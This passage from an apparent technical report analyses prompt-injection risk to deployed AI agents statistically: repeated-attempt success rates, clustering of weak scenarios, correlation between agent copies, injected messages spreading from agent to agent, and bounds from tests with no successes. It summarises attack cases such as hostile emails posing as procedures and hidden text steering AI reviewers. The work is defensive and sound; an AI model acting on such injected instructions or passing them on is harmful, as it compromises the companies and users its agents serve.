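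On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, so about a fifth of the attacks seem to have failed every time. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each run, independently of the others, practically all of them would have worked at least once in 25 tries. Even an attack with a 10% chance per run would have a 93% chance of working at least once in 25, so most of the attacks that never worked probably had a much lower chance.

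The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so the percentages are out of date. But the result suggests that a tester who runs each attack only once will miss some that work. It also suggests that an attacker who keeps resending a failed message soon gains less than the formula predicts, and would do better to write a new one. Identical messages are the easiest for a mail filter to block.

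### At least once, or every time?

Some benchmarks report pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. It looks similar to ASR@k, the chance that at least one run succeeds, but the two can differ widely. An attack that works half the time, independently on each run, has a 97% chance of working at least once in five runs and a 3% chance of working in all five.

In security tests, "pass" often means that the agent stayed secure. In that case, pass^k is the chance that the agent resists all k attacks, or 1 − ASR@k. Defenders care about this number, which can be much lower than the pass rate for a single run. An agent that stays secure in 99% of runs has only a 13% chance of staying secure across 200 independent runs.

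Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026), in *DUMA-Bench*, use pass^k in this sense. Their benchmark has 35 tasks in which an agent works with a simulated user while reading documents, notes and emails that may be hostile. If a task has n runs and the agent stayed secure in c of them, they estimate pass^k for that task as

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent that stayed secure in four out of five runs scores 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, for k = 2, and zero for k = 5. The score for the benchmark is the average over its tasks.

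A single attack succeeded 27.8% of the time, and at least one of five attempts succeeded 40.4% of the time. If the runs had been independent and the tasks equally difficult, the five-attempt figure would have been about 80%.

The gap was even larger for the seven tasks with an email assistant, where the hostile message posed as an official procedure. Agents failed in 48.5% of single runs. They failed at least once in five runs 57.1% of the time, while the formula gives 96%. On most of these tasks, a given agent seems to have failed either nearly every time or almost never.

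Some of this comes from how Aleksandrov and colleagues ran the test. They set the agents to respond as predictably as possible, so most of the variation between runs came from the simulated user. They also pooled several models and included a few control tasks with no attack. All three choices would make repeated runs of a task more alike than attempts on a single agent in ordinary use.

### Checking the formula against Claude Opus 5

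Anthropic reports both successful attempts and broken scenarios for Claude Opus 5, which is enough to check the formula. In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts that 200 attempts per scenario would break 67% of the 40 scenarios, or 27, but the attacker broke only 13.

In the computer-use test, the success rate per attempt was almost the same, at 0.54%. The formula gives 66%, or about nine of the 14 scenarios, but the attacker broke only one. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the chance of a result that low would have been less than 1 in 100,000.

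The formula fails because the successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. In the coding test, each scenario that broke did so three or four times on average, and in the computer-use test one scenario accounted for every success. After the first success in a scenario, further successes raise the share of attempts that succeed but not the share of scenarios that break. So as long as attempts are independent, differences between scenarios can only make ASR@k lower than the formula's value.

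The average rate describes both the weak and the strong scenarios poorly. In the computer-use test, the 0.54% average appears too high for the 13 scenarios that never broke, although 200 failures don't prove that a scenario is safe. It is about 14 times too low for the one that did break. An attacker would need nine attempts for an even chance of success in that scenario, compared with the 128 that the average implies.

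The formula does work for an attacker who keeps changing targets. Suppose three hypothetical attackers can each make 200 attempts within a large pool of scenarios that has the same mix of weak and strong ones as the computer-use test.

- An attacker who picks a new scenario at random for every attempt has a 0.54% chance each time, and so a 66% chance of at least one success.
- An attacker who picks one scenario at random and makes all 200 attempts there has a 7% chance.
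- An attacker who knows which scenarios are weak, and makes all 200 attempts at one of them, is almost certain to succeed.

The hostile mail reaching the company with 1,000 agents is probably closest to the first case, because its agents do many different tasks. The earlier estimate of a 78% chance of at least one compromise from 300 hostile messages can therefore hold even if the tasks differ greatly, as long as the messages aren't copies of a single email.

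### Other models and fewer attempts

The table compares the formula with measured results for several models. The results from Anthropic's own tests are for models with reasoning on and safeguards off. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's report on a Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate per attempt | ASR@k from the formula | Measured ASR@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
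| Claude Sonnet 5, browser | 10 | 0.93% | 9% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.7% | 31% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark of 1,130 attacks | 15 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, benchmark of 1,130 attacks | 15 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark of 1,130 attacks | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
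| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 17.8% | over 99.9% | 79% |

The measured rate is lower than the formula's estimate in every row, but the estimate is usually much closer with 10 or 15 attempts than with 100 or 200. (The 0.2% for Opus 5 is rounded, so the formula could give anything from about 2.2% to 3.7%.) With few attempts and a low success rate, most scenarios in which an attack succeeds have only one success, so few successes are repeats, which don't raise the measured rate.

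In the computer-use test for Opus 5, the formula's error grows with the number of attempts. Attacks on the weak scenario succeeded in about 15 of 200 attempts. A random ten of those attempts would include at least one success 55% of the time, which makes ASR@10 about 3.9% across the 14 scenarios. The formula gives 5.3%, which is about a third too high, and at 200 attempts its estimate is nine times the actual rate.

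Strong clustering can matter even with only ten attempts. In the browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only 11 of the 129 scenarios, but in those 11, more than 40% of attempts worked. Sonnet 5 had about 12 successful attacks spread over nine scenarios, so they hardly clustered, and the formula fits its results well.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card gives earlier results for Opus 4.6, with a much higher success rate. In a computer-use test, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the formula, an attacker would have a 99% chance of success after 24 attempts. But after 200 attempts, the attacker still hadn't succeeded in three of the 14 scenarios, so the ASR@200 was 78.6%. The attacker could refine its attacks between attempts, which should have pushed the result above the formula's prediction, but the differences between scenarios evidently mattered more.

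This test also shows that a model can improve on single attempts without becoming safer against a persistent attacker. Opus 4.6 cut the single-attempt rate by more than a third from the 28.0% of Opus 4.5, the previous version, but the ASR@200 was 78.6% for both. The newer model would help a company that expects one hostile message per task, but it would do little against an attacker who keeps trying, at least in those 14 scenarios.

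Opus 5 improved on both measures, and Anthropic says the next model, Opus 5.5, did about as well or better on every prompt injection test in its September 2026 system card.

### A model in which scenarios differ

If the average success rate can't predict what happens after hundreds of attempts, a tester could run them all, but that gets expensive, especially when each one is a long agent task. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) proposes a way to predict the result from fewer attempts.

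They studied jailbreaks, so their equivalent of a scenario is a harmful request that an attacker wants the model to answer. They assume that an attack has a separate fixed chance of success, θ, on each request, and that repeated attempts on the same request are independent. They also assume that θ follows a beta distribution across requests.

The beta distribution is a family of curves for probabilities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, determine the curve's shape, and the average of θ is α ÷ (α + β). When α is well below 1, as it was in most of the tests, the curve is highest near zero, which means that for many requests the attack almost never succeeds.

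An attack with a chance θ on a request fails N times in a row with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives the share of requests that are still unbroken after N attempts. For large N, it is approximately

1 − ASR@N ≈ A × N^(−α)

Here A is Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β), which is constant for a given combination of attack, model and grader. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers.

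In the simple formula, each further attempt breaks the same fraction of the remaining requests, so their number falls quickly. In this model, each tenfold increase in attempts breaks the same fraction. If α is 0.4, about 40% of the unbroken requests survive each tenfold increase. So if 40% survive 100 attempts, about 16% survive 1,000 and about 6% survive 10,000. The attacker's progress slows because the early attempts break the easy requests and leave the hard ones.

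To make a prediction, Feng and colleagues attack each request n times, estimate α from the number of successes on each, and then extend the curve from the last measured point:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

They tested this on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two graders. The attack methods were randomly scrambling the letters of a request, adding text written by a model trained for the purpose, and having another model rewrite the request. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to find the true rates, then gave their method only 100 of those attempts. Its predictions of ASR@1000 were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average.

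The comparison method was wrong by 12.04 points. It applied the simple formula to each request separately, using the share of the 100 attempts on that request that had worked instead of one average success rate, and then averaged the results. If all 100 attempts on a request failed, it predicted that the next 900 would fail too. It never overestimated the true rate. For the letter-scrambling attack on GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the graders, it predicted 77% and the beta model predicted 89%, while the true rate was 93%.

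A tester who uses one average for every scenario will overestimate what a persistent attacker can do, and a tester who assumes that every unbroken scenario is unbreakable will underestimate it.

### When the better attack changes

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. On a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, adding text from a trained model was more effective than scrambling letters, with fitted success rates of about 27% and 15%. By 15 attempts scrambling had overtaken it, and after 1,000 attempts scrambling had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the added text.

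The values of α explain the reversal. The added text had an α of only 0.16. It worked reliably on some requests and hardly ever on others, so trying again achieved little. Scrambling letters had an α of 0.37, and its successes were spread over more requests.

The same can happen when a tester compares agents. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 4.8, 7.14% of attempts succeeded with the model's reasoning on and 6.21% with it off, so reasoning seemed to make the model slightly less safe. But the attacker broke seven of the 14 scenarios with reasoning on and nine with it off. Neither difference is large enough to show which setting is safer, but a company could pick a different setting depending on which measure it uses.

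### How far to trust the beta model

The statistical model has only been tested on jailbreaks, with one set of requests and two language models well behind current ones. Each jailbreak in those tests was one prompt and one reply, while an agent may take dozens of steps after it reads an injection. The idea that some targets are weaker than others clearly carries over to agents, but it is still unknown whether a beta distribution describes the differences between agent scenarios.

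Even for jailbreaks, the beta distribution passed a statistical check in only 9 of the 12 combinations. It failed in the other three partly because the attack almost always or almost never worked on an unusually large number of requests. The predictions in those cases were still fairly accurate, but when they were wrong, they tended to be too low, which is more dangerous in a safety estimate than being too high.

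The model also implies that every request will break eventually, which may be false. For example, an agent with no tool for sending mail can't email the attacker, however often the attacker asks. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of the requests can never break, so ASR@N levels off at 1 − π.

The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. A beta distribution chosen to match the first and last of these rates gives 27% after ten attempts, which is below the measured rate, and 84% after 1,000.

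In a second model, 37% of the scenarios are unbreakable and each attempt on the others succeeds 7.5% of the time. This also matches the results for one and 100 attempts, and it gives 34% after ten, very close to the measured rate. It predicts that ASR@1000 would still be 63%. The second model fits better, but three measurements are too few to rule out a mixture of the two. A tester who needs to know what happens after 1,000 attempts would have to make many more than 100.

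The number of scenarios also limits accuracy. When Feng and colleagues used 40 requests instead of 159, their average error rose from 1.7 points to 2.9. That error is still small, but their attacks worked far more often than attacks on a robust agent do. The coding test of Opus 5 also had 40 scenarios. In 27 of them, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, and we can't tell from the results which of those are merely hard and which are impossible.

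For a fixed total number of attempts, testing more scenarios with fewer attempts at each may be better. Feng and colleagues simulated a test with 10,000 attempts, assuming an average success rate of about 9%, and estimated α most accurately with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. At rates below 1%, ten attempts would usually all fail, so a test of a robust agent would need more attempts per scenario. But the company would probably still learn more from 400 scenarios with 20 attempts each than from 40 with 200, since its agents will face far more than 40 kinds of task.

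Incoming mail also mixes attempts with harmless messages, so Feng and colleagues count only the hostile ones. If one message in 10,000 is hostile, an agent that reads a million messages has faced about 100 attempts. If these all target the same weakness, the beta model applies with N = 100. If each targets a randomly chosen weakness, the simple formula applies with the average success rate, as it does for the attacker who keeps changing scenarios.

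### The risk of getting caught

All of these formulas let the attacker carry on for as long as they like. In practice, a failed attempt may alert the security team, as Anthropic points out when it calls its own tests permissive. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of getting the attacker blocked for good. Failures that nobody notices change nothing, so the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

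p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.5% and the company notices 5% of failed attempts, the attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being blocked. Without blocking, the attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. If the company notices 10% of failed attempts instead, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked falls to just under 5%. Halving p would have about the same effect.

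This gives the company a second and possibly cheaper way to protect itself, since an agent that recognises a hostile message can report it automatically. However, the block has to keep the attacker out. An attacker who can return with a new address and a new message gets another 9% chance each time, and over eight attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

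## What happens when one message reaches many agents?

An attacker can send a working message to more than one target. Anthropic points out that a single injection in a public web page or shared document can compromise any agent that reads it, and the attacker doesn't need to know whose agents those are. The single-attempt success rate and ASR@k, which allows repeated tries at one target, don't measure how many agents such an attack would reach.

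Campaign exposure is the number of agents compromised before somebody stops the campaign. It has to be expressed as a distribution, giving the chance of no compromises, ten, or several hundred, because campaigns with the same average number of compromises can carry very different risks.

### One average, two risks

Suppose an attacker sends one email to all 1,000 of the company's agents, and emails of this kind compromise 1% of agents on average.

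At one extreme, each agent has a 1% chance of falling for the email, whatever happens to the others. The campaign then compromises about 10 of the 1,000 agents, give or take 3, and is almost certain to compromise at least one. At the other extreme, the agents share every weakness, so the email has a 1% chance of compromising all of them and a 99% chance of compromising none.

Both campaigns compromise 10 agents on average. If each compromise costs $6,980, as it does for agents that can pay invoices, the expected loss is about $70,000 per campaign in both cases. A company with independent agents would lose roughly that amount every time, while a company with identical agents would usually lose nothing but would lose $7 million in one campaign out of 100. If identical agents faced one campaign a week, the chance of all 1,000 being compromised at once within a year would be 41%.

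The chance of at least one compromise is a misleading way to compare the two cases. It is over 99.99% for the independent agents and 1% for the identical ones, so the identical agents look about 100 times safer even though they can all fail together. A high percentile can also mislead, because in 99% of campaigns the independent agents have at most 18 compromises and the identical ones have none.

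The cases differ in the average number of compromises in the worst 1% of campaigns, which is about 19 for the independent agents and 1,000 for the identical ones. In finance, this average is called expected shortfall.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve apply the same idea to groups of AI agents. They treat a prompt injection that works on every agent as a bank regulator would treat a shock that hits every bank. In their simulation, a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover bad outcomes. With 256 independent agents, the reserve falls to $153 per agent, because bad outcomes rarely hit most of them at once. With 256 agents that share a model, it falls only to $782 per agent. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the dollar amounts don't describe any real system, but they also prove that adding agents can never remove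 the risk that all of them share.

### How alike are a thousand copies?

The company's agents share a model, safeguards and probably most of their instructions, but they have different inboxes and tasks, and chance also affects how each one responds. So they should fall somewhere between the two extremes.

A correlation, ρ, can describe where. It is 0 if two agents that receive the same message succeed or fail independently, and 1 if they always share the same fate. If p is the average success rate, the chance that a message that has compromised one agent also compromises another is

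repeat rate = p + ρ(1 − p)

The average is 10 compromises in every row of the table, and only the correlation changes. The two middle rows are based on the assumption that each message has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, as in the model by Feng and colleagues.

| Correlation | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one compromise | Average in the worst 1% of campaigns |
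|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | over 99.99% | 19 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 35% | about 230 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 7% | about 640 |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the worst campaigns about 12 times as large as they would be with independent agents.

For copies that do the same task, the correlation seems to be much higher than that. *CARI* (2026) tested coding agents that asked an attacker-controlled program why a test had failed and received hostile advice. The experimenters sent ten different messages to Claude Code, each in 15 separate runs. Three of the messages worked every time and three never worked. The published rates for all ten imply a correlation of about 0.7 between two copies of Claude Code, and about the same for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ten messages are too few for a precise estimate, but the results are clearly far from independent.

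The reruns by Dziemian and colleagues support the same conclusion. For Claude Opus 4.5, an average success rate of 0.5% and a repeat rate of at least 50% imply a correlation of about 0.5 or more.

Research on ordinary mistakes gives similar numbers. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, asked copies of small open models the same quiz questions and compared their errors. The correlation between copies of one model was 0.68 on average. They convert correlations into an effective number of independent agents:

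effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 copies with a correlation of 0.68, this gives about 1.5. The number is only suggestive, because the correlation comes from wrong answers to quiz questions rather than compromises. In the experiments, raising the model's randomness setting from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54. Giving ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, cut it from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. The company might therefore benefit from writing different instructions for each department.

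### The same text in different situations

Those copies all faced the same situation, unlike the agents in a real company. *CARI* also tested how much the situation matters by putting the same text in three places: a project document, a log of the failure, and a direct reply from the program the agent was trying to fix.

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
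| Project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Direct reply | 93.3% | 97.8% |

So one message can be nearly harmless to agents in some situations and almost always compromise agents in others, even when they all run on the same model. If a company's agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and were split evenly between these situations, the message would compromise about 53% of them, or 530 out of 1,000. That would still be a disaster, even though the differences between situations kept the message from compromising every agent.

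The user's task also affects how often attacks succeed. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, but 49.1% on one security-related task.

Some attacks work in many situations with little change. One example is the simulation template that Dziemian and colleagues found. Another of their templates, a formal document claiming to replace the agent's usual rules, worked in eight of 41 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on Gray Swan's earlier competition, describes a template in which the attacker only had to fill in the harmful task. That template produced policy violations in 58%, 50% and 45% of the situations tested on three Gemini models. The competition included jailbreaks as well as injections, and those models are now old.

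Such templates show that the agents share weaknesses, but an attacker can adapt a template to each target, while a mass email usually has the same text for everyone. A single fixed email may therefore compromise fewer agents than the templates did.

### Would a second model help?

The company could run half of its agents on a different model, as a farmer might plant a second crop in case disease kills the first. Researchers call reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of growing only one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this reliance can make decisions worse overall even when nothing unusual happens.

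In the quiz experiments by Begin and colleagues, the correlation was 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between copies of one model. A second model would help, but different models still share many weaknesses. Zou reports that 15% to 50% of the attacks in the 2025 competition transferred to other models, depending on the model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* adds that models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses, so a second model from another developer is probably the better choice.

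Transfer also depends heavily on which model the attacker practised on. In the tests by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 transferred best to other models. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time. Some of this transfer may have occurred because participants saw an attack work on one model and adapted it for others.

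Two studies with different methods found that attacks transfer better from stronger models to weaker ones than the reverse. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), when an injection had hijacked GPT-5 on a task, other models could also be hijacked on that task 82.5% of the time on average. The injections that worked on the strongest model were roughly a subset of those that worked on the weaker ones. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested hidden text in scientific papers that asked AI reviewers for a high score. Text refined on GPT-5 raised DeepSeek's scores by 2.72 points, while text refined on DeepSeek raised GPT-5's by only 0.15.

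If weaknesses are nested like this, a second model protects the company mainly from attackers who practised on the weaker one. An attack that beats the stronger model will often beat both, so the worst campaign may be almost as large as before. Adding a model weaker than the first also exposes the company to many new attacks that compromise half of its agents. Mixing models makes most sense when they are about equally robust and have different weaknesses. The company can check whether their weaknesses differ by trying the attacks that beat each model on the other.

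### Minutes until the block

Compromises accumulate until somebody notices the message and removes it from the remaining inboxes. If the agents read at a steady rate, then

expected compromises = agents reading per minute × minutes until the block × share of readers compromised

Suppose the email compromises 30% of the agents that read it. The table shows the expected number of compromises among the 1,000 agents, with time measured in minutes from the first reading.

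| Time for all agents to read the email | Blocked after 1 minute | Blocked after 30 minutes | Never blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 hour | 5 | 150 | 300 |
| 8 hours | about 1 | 19 | 300 |

Responding within half an hour, which would be quick for a human security team, is too late if agents read mail as soon as it arrives. The company could hold mail from unknown senders for a few minutes or let a small group of agents read it first. Either measure would reduce its exposure without making the model more robust.

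The email is blocked only after a first warning, and how long that warning takes also depends on the message. Suppose one in 20 of the agents that resist the email reports it. If the email compromises 30% of its readers, the first report comes after about 29 readings on average, by which time about nine agents have been compromised. But if it compromises 98%, as the text in *CARI* did in its most favourable position, only one reading in 1,000 leads to a report, and there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 agents reports it. If every agent that resisted the email reported it, the first report would come after about 50 readings on average.

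The most dangerous messages are therefore likely to be the slowest to set off an alarm, so multiplying the average success rate by the average response time underestimates the damage. Nagaraj and Lee call this wrong-way risk, a term from banking. In their simulation, attacks make harmful actions more likely, harder to reverse and wider in reach, all at once. Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838, but the true figure is $1,775.

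Blocking a message also doesn't undo what the agents have already done. Nagaraj and Lee estimate the chance of recovery as the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. For a payment that nobody can recall, the chance of repair is zero. They conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, though their proof assumes that no reviewer can stop the action before it happens. If the company delayed large payments for a day, it would have time to detect a harmful one and stop it.

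### When an agent passes the message on

A hostile message can also tell the agent to send it to others, as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. The spread then depends on the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises, usually written R. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and each initial compromise leads to about 1 ÷ (1 − R) compromises in total, which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the message can spread through most of the company.

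Suppose a compromised agent forwards the message to ten colleagues' agents. At the average success rate of 1%, R, the average number of agents it compromises in turn, would be 0.1. But an agent only forwards a message that has already worked on it, so the right number to use is the repeat rate, the chance that a message that worked once will work again. At a repeat rate of 50%, R is 5. A company that used the average rate would expect the outbreak to die out when it was about to spread widely. Limiting how many messages an agent can send without approval would lower R directly.

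Several tests have shown that agents can pass injections on. In *CARI*, each compromised agent wrote the hostile instructions into a new test file, which the experimenters gave to a fresh agent. The instructions survived five such steps with all three models tested. This shows that a chain is possible, but not how often a deployed agent would come across such a file.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and that attacks designed to turn one compromise into a failure of the whole system succeeded 28% of the time. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), one model controlled three robots whose instructions appeared in sequence in a single prompt. An injection in the first robot's instructions affected each of the other two in three of five runs, while an injection in the last robot's instructions affected neither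 of the others in any of five runs. This suggests that the order mattered, though the sample was small.

Some agents also delegate parts of a task to other agents. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested commercial coding agents that do this and found that the failure rate depended on the weakest agent in the chain. If a company uses a robust model for its main agents and a cheap one for small subtasks, the whole system may be no safer than the cheap model.

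### The data that nobody publishes

There is a strong case for replacing the click rate with campaign exposure, because campaign exposure distinguishes ten small incidents from one disaster. It also depends on things the company controls, such as how fast its agents read and how soon it can block a message. An attack success rate wouldn't change if the company cut its response time from an hour to a minute.

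Calculating the damage when one message reaches many agents requires the correlation between agents and the time to detection, and almost nobody publishes either for agents at work. In the closest published measurement, *CARI* put ten agents belonging to different developers in contact with one malicious program and counted how many were compromised. The average was 8.5 for GPT-5.4-mini, 9.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.9 for Codestral. The program used the same ten messages in every trial, so the experiment couldn't show how the damage varies from one message to another. Nobody was trying to stop the attack, either.

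The correlation between agents is also hard to define. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any measure of how alike models are depends on what would count as independent behaviour, and on which models and test items the researcher includes. Prompt injection tests have the same problem. Suppose a test has 100 messages, each of which compromises a random half of the agents. The correlation is zero. Adding 900 messages that never work raises it to 0.47, even though the agents haven't changed, because they all respond the same way to the added messages.

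The repeat rate is 50% in both versions of that test, so it is probably the better number to publish. The company can also measure it directly, by taking each message that compromises an agent in testing and replaying it on copies of 100 other agents, each with its own user's mail and a typical task. It can then record how many are compromised, and how many read the message before the first agent reports it.

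## How small a risk can a test establish?

Testers can't measure a repeat rate until they find messages that work, and tests of well-defended agents sometimes find none. In Anthropic's browser test, the attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and none of the 1,290 attempts compromised Claude Opus 5 with the safeguards on. This result could mean that attacks of this kind can never work, but a low success rate could also produce it by luck. The company with 1,000 agents needs to know how high that rate might be.

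### The rule of three

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, 100 attempts have a 37% chance of all failing, so seeing no successes is weak evidence against a 1% success rate. If p is 3%, the chance is just under 5%.

Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The upper bound on p is then the value at which a zero would have exactly a 5% chance:

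(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, and the result is a 95% upper bound. (For 99% confidence, replace the 3 with 4.6.)

If each of the 129 browser scenarios is counted once, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3% of scenarios. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, it would be 0.23% of attempts. On the earlier assumptions, the company's agents receive about 3,650 hostile messages a year, so the upper limit would be about 84 compromises a year at the first rate and about 8 at the second, though the true number could still be zero.

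The 95% means that the method gives a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of tests. It isn't the probability that the true rate in this particular test is below the bound. To calculate that probability, a tester also has to specify how likely each possible rate seemed before the test.

Bounds are also useful for comparing models. With the same safeguards on, one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, which puts the upper bound at 3.6% of scenarios. No attempts succeeded against Opus 5, but a difference of one success is too small to show that it is safer with safeguards on. Opus 5 is clearly safer without them, since attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against it and 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

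### Attempts that fail together

The 1,290 attempts were almost certainly clustered by scenario rather than independent. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. An attacker who fails once in one of the other 118 scenarios will probably fail the next nine times too, so those nine attempts add little information.

The formula that gave the effective number of independent agents also works for attempts within a scenario. If a test has n attempts in total, with m in each scenario, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario, then

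effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to the browser test, where m is 10.

| Correlation within a scenario | Effective number of attempts | Approximate 95% upper bound per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,290 | 0.23% |
| 0.1 | 679 | 0.44% |
| 0.35 | 311 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 235 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 129 | 2.3% |

The results without safeguards imply a correlation of at least 0.35, so the bound is probably 1% or higher. A simpler calculation gives a similar figure. In the 11 scenarios where any attempt succeeded, about 44% of attempts did. If the same were true of any scenario still vulnerable with safeguards on, a bound of 2.3% of scenarios would be about 1% of attempts. The safeguards may have changed the correlation, though, and a test with no successes can't show whether they did. The cautious choice is to count scenarios and use 2.3%.

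Clustering also affects tests in which some attacks succeed. In the computer-use test of Opus 5, all the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, so the estimated success rate depends on whether the test happened to include that scenario. Treating the 2,800 attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 0.9%, which doesn't account for this dependence.

One way to allow for this is to resample whole scenarios, a method called the cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws a sample of 14 scenarios at random from the original 14, allowing repeats, and recalculates the success rate. This is done thousands of times. About 35% of the samples miss the weak scenario and give a rate of zero, while others include it two or three times. The resulting interval runs from 0% to 1.6%.

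Even that understates the uncertainty with so few scenarios. Finding one weak scenario in 14 is compatible with anywhere from 0.2% to 34% of such scenarios being weak. For the browser test with safeguards, the bootstrap would put the upper limit on risk at zero, because every draw from 129 zeros is also zero. The rule of three, applied to scenarios, gives an upper limit above zero.

Scenarios can be clustered as well. If a few people wrote the attacks for all 129 browser scenarios and often reused the same ideas, the effective sample size is below 129. Anthropic selected the scenarios instead of drawing them at random from real browsing, and a larger sample chosen in the same way wouldn't correct for that.

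### Three million failed attacks

To show that fewer than one hostile message in a million succeeds, a tester would need about three million independent attempts without a success. That is 375 times as many as Anthropic made in its coding test of Opus 5. If one attempt succeeded, the tester would need about 4.7 million. The company would take about 820 years to collect three million hostile messages from its own mail.

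The company may not need a bound that low. To expect less than one compromise a year from 3,650 hostile messages, it needs a success rate below 0.027%, which about 11,000 attempts could establish if they all failed. An automated tester could make that many attempts, but they would have to be nearly independent, so ten attempts at each of 1,100 scenarios might not be enough. A developer whose agents serve a thousand such companies would need 11 million failed attempts to expect less than one compromise a year across all of them.

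Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, testing for that rate directly would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

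Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because each improvement takes longer to demonstrate than the last. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures early, which leaves those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

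A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to rule that out seems to be another long period without failures. Anthropic has measured a trade-off of this kind in auto mode, the set of safeguards used in the browser test. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier against attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety firm. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

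That was a good trade, but testers can't simply add the new version's results to the old one's as a result. The same is true when a developer replaces the whole model. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, so a test that took a year would finish long after most users had switched to a newer model.

A record without successes is also a weaker guide to the future than it looks. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n scenarios without a success, the chance that the next k scenarios also have none is

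(n + 1) ÷ (n + k + 1)

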